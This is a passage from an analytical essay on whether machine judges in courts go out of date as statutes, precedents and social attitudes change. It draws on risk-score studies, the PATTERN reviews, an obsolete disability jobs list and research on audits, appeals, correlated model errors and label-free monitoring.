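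This seems to contradict Ovcharov's results, in which newer models did well on old cases. But his models only had to predict who won, and the winner is often the same under both versions of a statute. A machine judge also has to cite the right law, because the losing party may appeal.

Other tests suggest that models know the statutes of a particular period best. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), researchers asked models to recite Chinese provisions from 13 amended versions dating from 2000 to 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021–2022, close to the end of their training, and worse on older and newer ones. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash the name of a statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The models were right about 60% of the time, and extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Extra reasoning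 helped a lot with the easier question of whether a named version was in force on a given date, raising both models' scores above 90%.

Retrieval with a date filter also helps. On German questions that required an older version of a statute, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time without retrieval and about 80% with filtered retrieval. Prior and colleagues found that web search worked better for recent events than for older ones, probably because search engines rank current pages higher. The software therefore has to select law by the date of the events, and somebody has to keep every old version of the statutes.

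These tests all concern changes that a legislature wrote down and dated, so they don't measure whether a model keeps up with gradual changes in the meaning of words, such as who counts as "family" or "reasonable".

### Overruled precedents

Changes made by courts are harder to track than amendments because the old judgment stays in the database unchanged. Lawyers use commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite to check whether a case is still good law. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that these services employ teams of legal editors who read later decisions and flag the precedents that those decisions weaken. A machine judge could use the same flags, but it would then rely on human editors to notice the change.

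Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could do some of this reading. They collected 236 instances of the US Supreme Court expressly overruling earlier decisions. They gave five models the full text of each overruling case, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them correctly 73% of the time, and GPT-5 71%. The other three models did much worse. Common mistakes included finding only one of several overruled cases and naming a case that the opinion merely mentioned.

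GPT-5 scored 82% on overrulings since 1954 but only 35% on those from before 1882, although the older group contained just 17 cases. When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, Gemini returned "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 almost never did, but it wrongly returned "false" 55 times. Wrong "false" answers would be more dangerous in a machine judge, because it would go on applying overruled precedents.

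These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task was easier than a machine judge's would be, because the researchers gave the model the overruling case. A court's system would have to find that case itself, perhaps among thousands that cite the same precedent.

Zhang and colleagues included only cases in which a majority said outright that it was overruling an earlier decision. The Court of Appeal's ruling for Miss Fox would not have qualified, because most of the court treated Gammans as a decision for its own time instead of overruling it. A model reading that judgment would have had to infer that county courts should no longer follow Gammans.

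## What happened to scoring tools and fact tables left in use

Courts and government offices have used simple decision aids for ten or twenty years, including scores that predict who will be arrested again and tables of facts that officials consult when they decide claims. Officials kept using some of these aids long after the facts behind them had changed, so their history is the closest thing we have to a long-term test of a machine judge. No court has yet left a language model in charge of its decisions for as many years.

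### How a risk score works

A criminal risk score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again. To build one, researchers work out which facts in people's records went together with later arrests and give each fact a number of points. Judges may see these scores when setting bail or sentencing, and prison officials use them to help decide whom to release early.

US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, which adds up points for as many as 15 items. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any new offense and violent offenses. Under the scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a 35-year-old man with a fairly long criminal record gets 21 points for his age and 32 for his record on the general scale. A high school diploma takes off 2 points, and having no need for drug treatment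 takes off 6. If no other item applies, his total is 45, which counts as medium risk. When he turns 41, his total drops by 7 points to 38, which counts as low risk.

Whether a prisoner is rated low or medium risk affects how soon he gets out. Eligible prisoners at low risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days served, while those at medium risk earn 10 and have to petition the warden before they can use the credits.

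To validate a score, researchers apply it to people who were not in the original data and compare the predictions with what those people went on to do. They check whether the people who got into trouble had higher scores than those who didn't, usually by calculating the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

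They should also check calibration, which means whether the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 40% of the people given a 40% chance of arrest are later arrested. A tool can rank people correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose three defendants have true risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the tool gives them 10%, 20% and 40%. The ranking is correct, but a judge who detains everyone above 30% will jail the third defendant by mistake, because that defendant's true risk is only 20%.

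### Two generations of Chicago children

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model built on one generation is used on the next. The data came from a long-running study of 1,057 people who were children or teenagers in Chicago in the mid-1990s. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988 and the younger group in the mid-1990s. The data included each person's temperament, family and neighborhood, recorded at roughly the same ages, and Illinois arrest records up to 2020.

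The researchers trained models on the older group to predict whether someone would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to the younger group. This is a time-split test, divided by birth year instead of court term. One model used six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, the caregiver's marital status and how recently the caregiver's family had immigrated. Another could use 35 factors.

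Both models were almost perfectly calibrated for the older group but predicted far too many arrests for the younger group. The researchers measured this with a slope, which is roughly the share of the predicted risk that came true. For the younger group, the six-factor model's slope was 0.53, so only about 21% of people given a 40% chance of arrest were arrested. The model therefore overpredicted arrests by about 89% (1 divided by the slope, minus 1).

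| Model trained on the older group | Slope for the younger group | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six classic factors | 0.53 | 89% |
| 35 factors | 0.64 | 56% |
| Six factors plus arrest at 17 or 18 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 35 factors plus arrest at 17 or 18 | 0.74 | 35% |

The last two rows predict arrest between 19 and 24, because the models already use arrests at 17 and 18.

The sociologist Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, put the overprediction at "up to nearly 90 percent" in Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice*, and at "more than 50 percent" in *Marked by Time* (2026). The first figure matches the six-factor model, and the second is true of both models in the first two rows.

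The overprediction appeared in every racial group the researchers examined, so it isn't just a form of racial bias. It ranged from 67% to 122% with six factors and from 43% to 79% with 35 factors.

The AUC, the usual accuracy measure, fell only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the 35-factor model between the older and younger groups, even though the model's predictions became too high by more than half. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would probably have concluded that the model was still fine. The six-factor model's AUC fell further, from 0.726 to 0.669.

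Montana and colleagues also found that models trained on the two generations often identified different people as most at risk. When both models ranked the younger group, on average only 53% of the people in one model's riskiest quarter were also in the other's. Different methods trained on the older group had more overlap, between 65% and 98%. But those methods had all learned from the same people, so some of the extra disagreement between generations may come from chance differences between two fairly small samples. The evidence that the models overestimated the risk is stronger.

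### Why more risk factors didn't solve it

Most major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s. Sampson writes in Vital City that drug arrests fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and that by age 20, children born in the mid-1990s had been arrested at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. Ordinary risk factors describe how one child differs from another, so an individual's file might contain no sign of a change that affected a whole generation.

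The researchers tried to correct the bias by adding the neighborhood's poverty rate and other census figures from when each child was 9, 13 and 17, but this made no difference. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have a lot of discretion, barely changed the results either. An earlier paper from the same project, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had discussed whether criminal records might correct the bias. As the table shows, adding a recent arrest reduced the error, but it remained large.

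Montana and colleagues retrained the six-factor model on the younger group and found that a simpler repair, lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same proportion, wouldn't be enough because some of the factors now had different effects. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older group but a higher chance in the younger one. Being male and having low self-control mattered about as much as before. Which factors changed depended on how the researchers set up the model, so the immigrant result may not be reliable by itself.

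Sampson's best example is self-control. People born in the 1980s with high self-control were arrested at the same rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. He concludes that the meaning of self-control changed. The retrained model's results suggest a narrower reading, in which low self-control still raised a person's risk relative to others of the same generation by about as much as before, but the whole generation's risk was lower.

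This is concept drift. An earlier analysis of the same data found that changes in policing had contributed about as much to it as changes in how young people behaved.

The study has some limits as evidence for courts. It followed a sample of ordinary children, and Montana and colleagues say it still needs to be repeated with people who have already been arrested or convicted. Its models weren't tools in actual use, although they ranked people at least as well as such tools do. Many of the declines in crime have since stopped or reversed, so a tool corrected for the low-crime years might err in the other direction and predict too few arrests.

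Even so, some real tools go at least as long without an update as the gap between the two generations. The agency that advises New York City's courts on bail developed a tool in 2003 to predict who would miss a court date and used it unchanged until 2020. According to Montana and colleagues, tools commonly go ten years or more between updates. They add that human judges may also be slow to notice social change, and that nobody has established how well judges do.

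### A tool that has to be rechecked every year

PATTERN is a good test of whether regular checks prevent this. The First Step Act, the 2018 law that created it, requires the US Justice Department to review and validate it every year and publish the results. Its developers trained it on about 150,000 people released from federal prison between 2009 and 2013, then tested it on about 74,000 released in the next two years.

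The first review, published in January 2021, mainly found mistakes by the developers. For example, they had counted each day of work in prison industries as a completed work program, and had counted people who took part in other programs as having finished them. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that when consultants corrected the data, the weights changed for 37 of 60 items across the four scales. About one prisoner in ten would have had a different risk level, and more than 4% would have crossed the line that determines how much credit they can earn.

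Prison staff had also been making errors. When the bureau recalculated every prisoner's score by computer, more than 20% had a different risk level from the one staff had worked out by hand. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. None of this was drift, but a court that certified a machine and never checked it again would miss mistakes like these too.

The Justice Department adopted a rebuilt version in spring 2022. The consultants had corrected the old records and repeated the original calculation, so the new weights were still based on people released between 2009 and 2013. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Congress's audit agency, lists this version as the latest.

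By the reviewers' measures, PATTERN has held up fairly well. The AUCs of its four scales ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 among people released in fiscal year 2019, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for the same version among people released from 2014 to 2017. It held up despite some change in its inputs. For instance, the share of prisoners with at least one disciplinary report rose from 26% in the training data to 37% among those released in 2016.

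A likely reason is that the overall risk hardly changed. Of the people in the training data, 47.7% were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years, compared with 44.6% of those released in 2017 and 44.8% of those released in 2019. In Chicago, by contrast, arrests had halved. So a score for people leaving prison may stay accurate for longer than a score for young people in general.

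The reviews found one error that may be growing. Among men with the same general risk score, Black men released in 2014 and 2015 were about as likely as white men to be arrested again. The tool overpredicted Black men's risk relative to white men's by 2% for those released in 2016 and 3% for those released in 2017. The National Institute of Justice says this "may suggest a time trend". For Black women, the overprediction was 6% to 7% in the 2021 review and nearly 8% for those released in 2019. The reviewers think changes in arrest rates may partly explain the overprediction, but they don't think this is the full explanation for Black women, because the problem was already present in the training data.

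Annual checks have helped by making the problem visible, but the Justice Department has not fully solved it. The department said in 2022 that the rebuilt version "will neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues", according to NCJA's *DOJ tweaks risk assessment tool to help minority prisoners*. The attorney general moved the boundaries between risk levels that year, which reduced the effect on minority prisoners. The prison bureau is also looking into predicting new convictions instead of new arrests, but in August 2024 it did not yet know when it would have the data. GAO reports that the overprediction has worsened for Black men and women and eased for Hispanic men.

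The checks are also slow. The August 2024 review covered people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers had to follow them for three years, and the report came out almost two years after that. The prisons only began using PATTERN in January 2020, so all four reviews tested it on people released before then. As of January 2026, the 2024 review was still the most recent.

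If a court replaced its machine every three years, as Volokh suggests, and judged it by three-year outcomes, each machine would be retired before its results arrived. A court could learn a good deal from one-year outcomes instead, since for men released in 2019, the general scale had an AUC of 0.750 after one year and 0.775 after three.

Later results will be harder to interpret because the next group includes the first prisoners whose scores could have affected their release. It also includes people released early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who was released and whom the police arrested.

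### A list of jobs from another era

Tables of facts can go out of date too. Adults generally qualify for US disability benefits only if they can neither do their old job nor adjust to a different one. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), before the government can deny a claim because the person could do other work, it needs evidence that this work "exists in significant numbers in the national economy". Officials get that evidence from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a list of jobs and what each requires.

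The Labor Department created the list in 1938 and stopped updating it in 1991, according to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*. It contains more than 12,000 occupations, and AARP, an organization for older Americans, says most entries date from 1977 or earlier. The list therefore includes many jobs that hardly anyone does now.

This came to light because people who lost their claims complained. The government lost several cases in federal court over particular jobs on the list. Then the Washington Post reported on a former electrician who had been refused benefits after a judge decided that he or she could find work sorting nuts, inspecting dowels or processing eggs. VCPost's *Social Security Administration Scraps Jobs List That Denied Disability Benefits* (2024) says the agency acted after that story.

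In June 2024 the agency stopped using 114 of the occupations, including log scaler and watch repairer. *Two new emergency messages address reliance on some isolated and obsolete jobs*, from NOSSCR, an association of lawyers and others who represent claimants, reports that the agency looked at employment in nine regions of the country and found 35 broad occupational groups with fewer than 1,000 workers per region. The 114 jobs belonged to those groups. Officials now need stronger evidence before they can rely on another 13 jobs that courts had questioned. Nut sorter is one of the 13, so an official could still, in principle, cite it as work a claimant can do.

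The change removed less than 1% of the list and dealt only with jobs that had become rare. An office job that still employs many people might now require computer skills that it didn't in 1977, and a count of workers wouldn't show this. The agency has been developing a replacement, the Occupational Information System, which its project page describes as unfinished. Most of the old list remains in use until the replacement is ready.

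The electrician's case also shows the risk of relying on a human to catch outdated information. The human judge presumably knew that nut sorting was not a common career, but followed the official list, which classed it as one. A machine judge with retrieval would face the same problem if its approved source were out of date, though current employment figures would be easy enough to add.

### Predictions and judgments

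Researchers could identify all these errors by counting something. Montana and colleagues counted arrests, and the Social Security Administration counted workers. Sometimes decades passed before anybody did the count, but afterward there was little room to argue about whether the old figures were wrong.

Even predictions are not always simple to check. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. Sampson also warns that a high score can help cause the crime it predicts, because someone who loses a job or an apartment over the score may be more likely to offend. The tool would then look more accurate than it should.

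Many legal decisions don't predict anything. In November 1974 a county court judge decided that Miss Fox was not a member of Jack Wright's family. If she had accepted this and moved out, nothing that happened afterwards to her or the house could have shown that the decision was wrong. The only way to check such a decision is to ask someone else to judge the same question, which is why a machine judge needs reference judgments.

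The figures in this section can't be converted into an error rate for judgments about what is reasonable. The 89% overprediction measures how far arrests in Chicago had moved, and attitudes to unmarried couples might change much faster or more slowly. The history of neglect is more likely to apply to machine judges. New York kept its bail tool for 17 years and the disability list went without updates for more than 30, even though people could count their errors. Officials would have fewer warning signs if a machine's standard of reasonableness went out of date.

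A single decision can involve both a prediction and a judgment. Suppose a court jails defendants before trial if a scoring tool puts their risk of fleeing above 40%. If the tool starts to exaggerate that risk, records of missed hearings will eventually show the error, at least for defendants who were released, and engineers can correct it. But if the public came to think that a 40% risk no longer justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, the tool's predictions would still be accurate and the records would look the same as before.

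## Whether decline can be detected without human judges

Reference judgments are expensive because a qualified person has to read each file and decide the case again. A court that adopted a machine to save judges' time will not want to pay for many of them. Monitoring the machine would be much cheaper, because the court already has records of the cases that arrive, the machine's decisions and perhaps a confidence score for each. Software can use these records to detect some kinds of input shift, but no software can use them to detect a change in the right answers.

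### Two countries with identical records

Suppose two countries use the same machine to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claimant belonged to the tenant's family. When both countries certified the machine, it was right 95% of the time. The same cases arrive in both countries, so the machine gives the same decisions with the same confidence. But attitudes have changed in one country, and the right answer there is now the opposite in a fifth of the cases, while the right answers in the other country haven't changed.

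In the changed country, the machine is still right in 95% of the cases that attitudes didn't affect. In the affected fifth, its old correct answers are now wrong and only its old mistakes are right. If those mistakes were spread evenly, its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 77%, but the two countries' records of cases and decisions don't differ. Any statistic calculated from them is therefore the same in both countries, whether it uses a hundred records or ten million.

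Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an examiner who knows exactly how the old cases should have come out and how often each kind of case arrives now can work out an arbitrary machine's current accuracy only if a further assumption leaves just one possibility for p(y|x), the right answers to today's cases. Measuring the machine's accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the right decisions.

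A machine judge might avoid errors by returning every answer that seems plausible, but this can make its output less useful. If it answered "yes or no" to every claim, for example, it would never be wrong but would not decide any of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two situations with identical observable data but different right answers, and proves that any method reliable in both must return unnecessarily long lists of answers in one of them.

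These proofs apply to someone who sees only the old answers, the new cases and the machine's output. A court can also use outside evidence about the right answers, such as an amendment to a statute or a published survey. So the proofs show that the court needs some outside evidence, but it doesn't have to come from judges.

### What automatic monitoring can catch

Monitoring works much better when the court can safely assume that the right answers have not changed. It can then estimate the machine's current accuracy by taking its accuracy on each kind of case from the certification test and weighting it by how often that kind now arrives. For the hypothetical tenancy machine, this calculation gave an accuracy of 89.6% when unmarried partners' share of claims rose to 30%, and it needed no new human decisions. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods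 for estimating performance commonly assume that only the inputs have shifted.

Garg and colleagues propose estimating a machine's accuracy from its confidence. If the machine got 95% of its test cases right, their software finds the confidence level that 95% of those cases exceeded. The share of new cases that exceed the same level is then the estimated accuracy. In tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in the changed country, the software would still report 95%, because the machine's confidence that unmarried partners are not family would be as high as before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a blind spot of all such confidence-based estimates.

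*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which creates many slightly different versions of a model and measures how often they disagree with the original on new cases. Unusually frequent disagreement suggests that the training data don't settle those cases. The method did well on medical records and images, but the proof that it detects failures assumes that the right answers haven't changed. If it were applied to a tenancy machine trained in 1950, it might flag Mr Fitzpatrick's claim, because a same-sex couple would be unfamiliar. It would be much less likely to flag Miss Fox's, because Gammans was a clear precedent on almost the same facts.

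Some developers openly state the assumption that the standard for labeling has not changed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which introduces a monitoring tool, tells users to make sure that the "labeling concept" has stayed the same. But a court worried about changing attitudes wants to find out whether that concept has changed.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with a change halfway through. A detector that received only the inputs detected a new mix of cases after about 1,000 of them, but it missed every change in the rule linking cases to answers (concept drift). A monitor that also received the right answers detected every change of both kinds. Delaying the answers by 1,000 or 2,000 cases delayed its detection of a new rule by the same number. A court whose only reference judgments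 come from appeals that take two years can therefore expect to detect concept drift roughly two years late.

The mix of cases and the right answers often change together. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark results in which detectors without access to the right answers missed concept drift unless the inputs had also shifted. In England, for example, unmarried couples became more common as the stigma faded. A rise in claims by unmarried partners would have been a good reason to reconsider Gammans, but it couldn't have shown how the court should decide.

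### What an audit costs

The court could pay for an audit in which people decide a random sample of the machine's cases again without seeing its decisions. The number of cases they need depends on how small a decline the court wants to detect, and on what chance it will accept of a false alarm or of missing a real decline. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real decline.

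If the auditors are always right, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 150 cases. Detecting a fall to 92.5% takes about 540, because the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the decline. Han, Qu and colleagues derive the same relationship for their own audit.

Real auditors make mistakes. If an auditor is right with probability a, the share of yes-or-no cases in which the auditor and the machine agree is

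a × accuracy + (1 − a) × (1 − accuracy),

provided that their errors are independent. The last part counts the cases in which both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. With auditors who are right 80% of the time, agreement is 77% when the machine is 95% accurate and 74% when it is 90% accurate. The fall of five points now looks like three, and the court needs about 1,250 cases to detect it.

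If each case takes half a day, 1,250 cases will occupy about three judges for a year. Having three auditors vote on each case would reduce the number of cases to about 520 but require about 1,560 decisions. Giving more cases to single auditors therefore takes less work.

The calculation also assumes that the court knows how accurate its auditors are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that AI evaluators' errors bias a raw accuracy score. The same is true of the auditors' errors, and correcting the bias requires an estimate of how often they are wrong. Suppose the auditors' accuracy slips from 80% to 75% without anyone noticing, while the machine's stays at 95%. The auditors' agreement with the machine drops to 72.5%, and the court will wrongly conclude that the machine's accuracy has fallen to 87.5%.

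Auditors who share the machine's outdated view are a much bigger problem. In the changed country, they would agree with the machine as often as before, so re-deciding every case would not reveal the decline. If half of the auditors had noticed the change and none made other mistakes, the machine would appear 86% accurate instead of 77%. But the auditors would also disagree with each other about the affected cases, which would be useful evidence. The court can see this disagreement only if it sometimes gives the same cases to more than one auditor.

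Auditors can check far fewer cases if they know which kind of claim to examine. When the right answer for unmarried partners reversed in the earlier tenancy example, the machine's overall accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Detecting that drop with a random sample takes about 600 cases, even with perfect auditors. Among the partners' claims, accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, and ten of those claims would be enough to detect the drop. Partners bring one claim in twenty, so a clerk could find ten by going through about 200 files. A sensible court would combine a random sample, which can catch declines nobody suspected, with small audits of the kinds of claim where it has reason to suspect a decline.

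### Why appeals are a poor sample

Appellate judges already review some decisions, and Hasday would use their rulings to score machines. But the losing party chooses whether to appeal, usually after considering the cost and the chance of winning. People harmed by an outdated rule may be the least likely to appeal, because the precedents are against them.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 500 wrong. The losing parties appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 675 appeals. If the appeal court is always right, 200 of them succeed, or about 30%. Attitudes then change, and another 500 decisions a year become wrong. Most of the people who lose these cases have little money, and their lawyers tell them the law is settled, so only 2% of the 500 decisions are appealed. There are now 660 appeals, of which 210 succeed. The number of errors has doubled,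 but the success rate has risen only from 30% to 32%, and the number of appeals has fallen slightly.

The figures can also change when the machine stays the same. For example, if the government starts paying for tenants' lawyers, more of the mistakes the machine was already making will reach the appeal court.

Appeals may still be good enough for Hasday's main purpose, comparing machines with human judges. If a court assigns cases at random and losing parties are equally willing to appeal decisions by either, the distortion affects both alike. But people may challenge a machine more readily than a person, and even a fair comparison would not show how many mistakes go unchallenged. To find that out, the court also has to audit cases that nobody appealed.

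### When the machine writes the record

Examiners might also compare the machine's decisions with the court's recent ones. Human judges made all of these at first, but as the machine takes over, it makes more and more of them, so examiners would increasingly be comparing the machine with itself.

The machine in the changed country is now right 77% of the time. If human judges there have kept up perfectly, it scores 77% against a record made entirely by them. Once the machine has made half of the decisions in the record, its answers match all of its own decisions and 77% of the judges', so its score rises to 88.5%. Once it has made nine-tenths of them, it scores 97.7%, which is higher than the 95% it scored when it was actually 95% accurate.

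A similar problem arises if human judges sign the decisions but usually adopt the machine's proposals. Retraining on this record would also be a problem, since the new model would mostly learn the old machine's answers. Ovcharov's retrained models recovered from drift because they had up to 120,000 recent decisions by human judges to learn from. A court can limit the damage by recording which decisions a machine made or influenced and leaving them out of both tests and training data. Enough decisions have to remain, and they shouldn't come only from unusual cases.

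If other courts have to follow the machine's rulings, those rulings are in one sense the law, and a machine that repeats them is applying the law correctly. Measuring agreement with precedent therefore can't show that the law has gone wrong. Someone who thinks it has needs to ask people who are free to disagree with precedent.

### A sentencing rule that many judges stopped following

US federal sentencing shows what happens when judges may decline to follow guidelines. Judges must calculate a guideline range for each offender, but since 2005 they have been able to impose a sentence outside it, called a variance, if they give reasons. The courts send the sentencing documents to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes most of the guidelines.

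The U.S. sentencing guideline for people who possess, receive or distribute child pornography, but did not produce it, recommends a longer sentence if the offender used a computer. As the technology spread, this increase stopped distinguishing worse offenders from others. In fiscal year 2019, over 95% of offenders received it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021). Another increase, for having 600 or more images, applied to 77.2%. The average minimum sentence recommended under the guideline rose from 98 months in 2005 to 136 months in 2019.

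Only 30.0% of these offenders received a sentence within the range in 2019, while 59.0% received a variance below it. Judges imposed most of these variances without prosecutors' support, accounting for 42.2% of all sentences for these offenders. U.S. Sentencing Commission figures for all federal crimes show variances in only 25.0% of cases that year, even counting those above the range. A federal district court opinion published by FindLaw notes that 55.6% of these offenders received a downward variance in 2022. The court reasoned that applying the guideline mechanically could create the disparity that guidelines are meant to prevent.

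Suppose a machine had applied the guideline exactly. Its records would have made the input shift easy to see, because nearly everyone was receiving the computer increase. But the shift alone would not have shown that the sentences were too long, since Congress might have wanted longer sentences for everyone. The commission reviewed the guideline in 2012 partly because it had noticed a steady rise in sentences below the range, which suggested that human judges increasingly thought the guideline too severe.

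The human decisions also gave some idea of what a better rule might look like. The commission says the guideline doesn't adequately account for two factors it considers important: involvement in an online community of offenders and other sexually abusive conduct. Judges appeared to consider both. Offenders with neither factor received an average of 71 months, compared with 134 months for those who had engaged in abusive conduct.

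Individual judges were very inconsistent. Among 119 possession offenders with the same guideline calculation, sentences ranged from probation to 228 months. Any one of those judges would have made a poor auditor, but the general movement below the guideline range was still clear across more than a thousand cases, because the judges' errors were at least partly independent.

Even so, these sentences weren't fully independent of the guideline. Judges began with the calculated range, and the average sentence rose from 91 to 103 months as the range went up. The variances may therefore understate how far judges disagreed with the guideline. To avoid this problem, an audit of a machine judge should have people decide before they see its answer.

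The variances don't prove that the judges were right. Congress wrote several of these increases itself, and a textualist could say that the judges had drifted while the guideline stayed correct. Noticing the problem didn't fix it either. The commission asked Congress in 2012 for authority to revise the guideline, and by June 2021 Congress had not acted. Still, the judges' decisions made the disagreement public, and Congress could have settled it either way. Judges also decide these cases regularly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offenses* counts 1,432 cases in 2025. If a machine decided such cases, the court would have to pay people to produce the same information.

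### Comparing machines with each other

Comparing the answers of two machine judges requires no human judge, and if they disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. But the comparison can't detect errors that both machines make.

A court that monitors two machine judges only by how often they disagree can miss a decline that affects both. Suppose each machine is 95% accurate and their errors are independent. They disagree in 9.5% of cases and are both wrong in 0.25%. If changing attitudes then reverse the right answer in a fifth of cases and neither machine is updated, they still disagree in 9.5% of cases but are both wrong in about 18%.

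Current models don't make independent errors even without drift. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli measures the overlap with the formula

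effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Applied to human annotators, the same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

A large panel of machine judges can make an outdated answer look more trustworthy. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel's answers would therefore be steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased.

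Buying machine judges from different developers may only slightly reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of open models on true and false statements. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

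Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no reference judgments. They give both models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both statements is wrong about one, so if both models do this, they must share an error. But the check misses an error when a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. An outdated tenancy machine would probably do this, accepting the statement that Miss Fox was not family and rejecting the statement that she was.

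Comparing machine judges is more useful when they differ in what they could have learned about the change. If a model trained on text up to 2035 often disagrees with one trained up to 2030 about claims by unmarried partners, a court has good reason to audit those claims first. The newer model isn't necessarily right, and much of its training text will also be old.

### Complaints and opinion surveys

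Complaints can also help detect decline. They helped expose the outdated list of jobs used in US disability claims, and a tenants' organization might notice a pattern that no single tenant could see. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy. Some people accept a wrong decision because they assume the machine knows the law, and others complain about correct decisions that they dislike. The court should treat a cluster of complaints as a reason to re-decide ten or twenty similar cases, and keep its random audit for cases that drew no complaints.

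Opinion surveys provide evidence about attitudes without using judges, and for some legal standards, such as the ordinary-man test for "family", they come close to measuring the right answer. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults could estimate the share of adults who would call an unmarried partner family, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If pollsters had asked this question every year from 1950, the courts would have had better evidence than their own impressions when they had to decide whether attitudes had changed by 1961, the year Mr Wright died.

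Even then, a judge would have to decide what the survey results meant. The legal test sets no threshold, such as 51% or 70% of the public, at which the ordinary man's view changes. Respondents also respond to a short description, while a judge hears evidence about a particular couple. And somebody has to think of the question before a pollster can ask it. Few people would have commissioned a survey about tenancy succession in 1961.

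Surveys are no help when the court has to protect people from public opinion, as in Korematsu. They are also a poor guide to technical questions, since most people who haven't heard the engineering evidence can't say whether a landlord maintained a boiler properly.

### AI auditors with a small human sample

In the most promising substitute, an AI auditor re-decides thousands of cases, and human judges re-decide a random sample of a few hundred of them. The court then uses the differences between the human and AI verdicts in that sample to correct the AI's overall estimate.

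In the changed country, an AI auditor with the same outdated attitudes might report that the machine is 95% accurate, while the human sample would show an accuracy of around 77%. The court would subtract the 18-point difference and get roughly the right figure, but nearly all the useful information would have come from the humans.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much human effort an AI auditor can save. If the auditor is no more accurate than the machine it checks, the best correction can at most halve the number of human decisions needed. The audit that needed 150 perfect human decisions would still need at least about 75. The savings in their experiments were usually smaller. An auditor that makes half as many mistakes as the machine could in theory save up to three-quarters of the human work. But a court that suspects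 drift can't assume its auditor is more accurate than the machine, because an auditor that was more accurate last year may have missed the same change.

An AI auditor's high agreement with humans in the past doesn't guarantee that it can detect decline either. Dorner and colleagues show that an auditor can agree with the correct verdict in 90% of cases and still misstate the accuracy of the machine it audits by ten percentage points in either direction.

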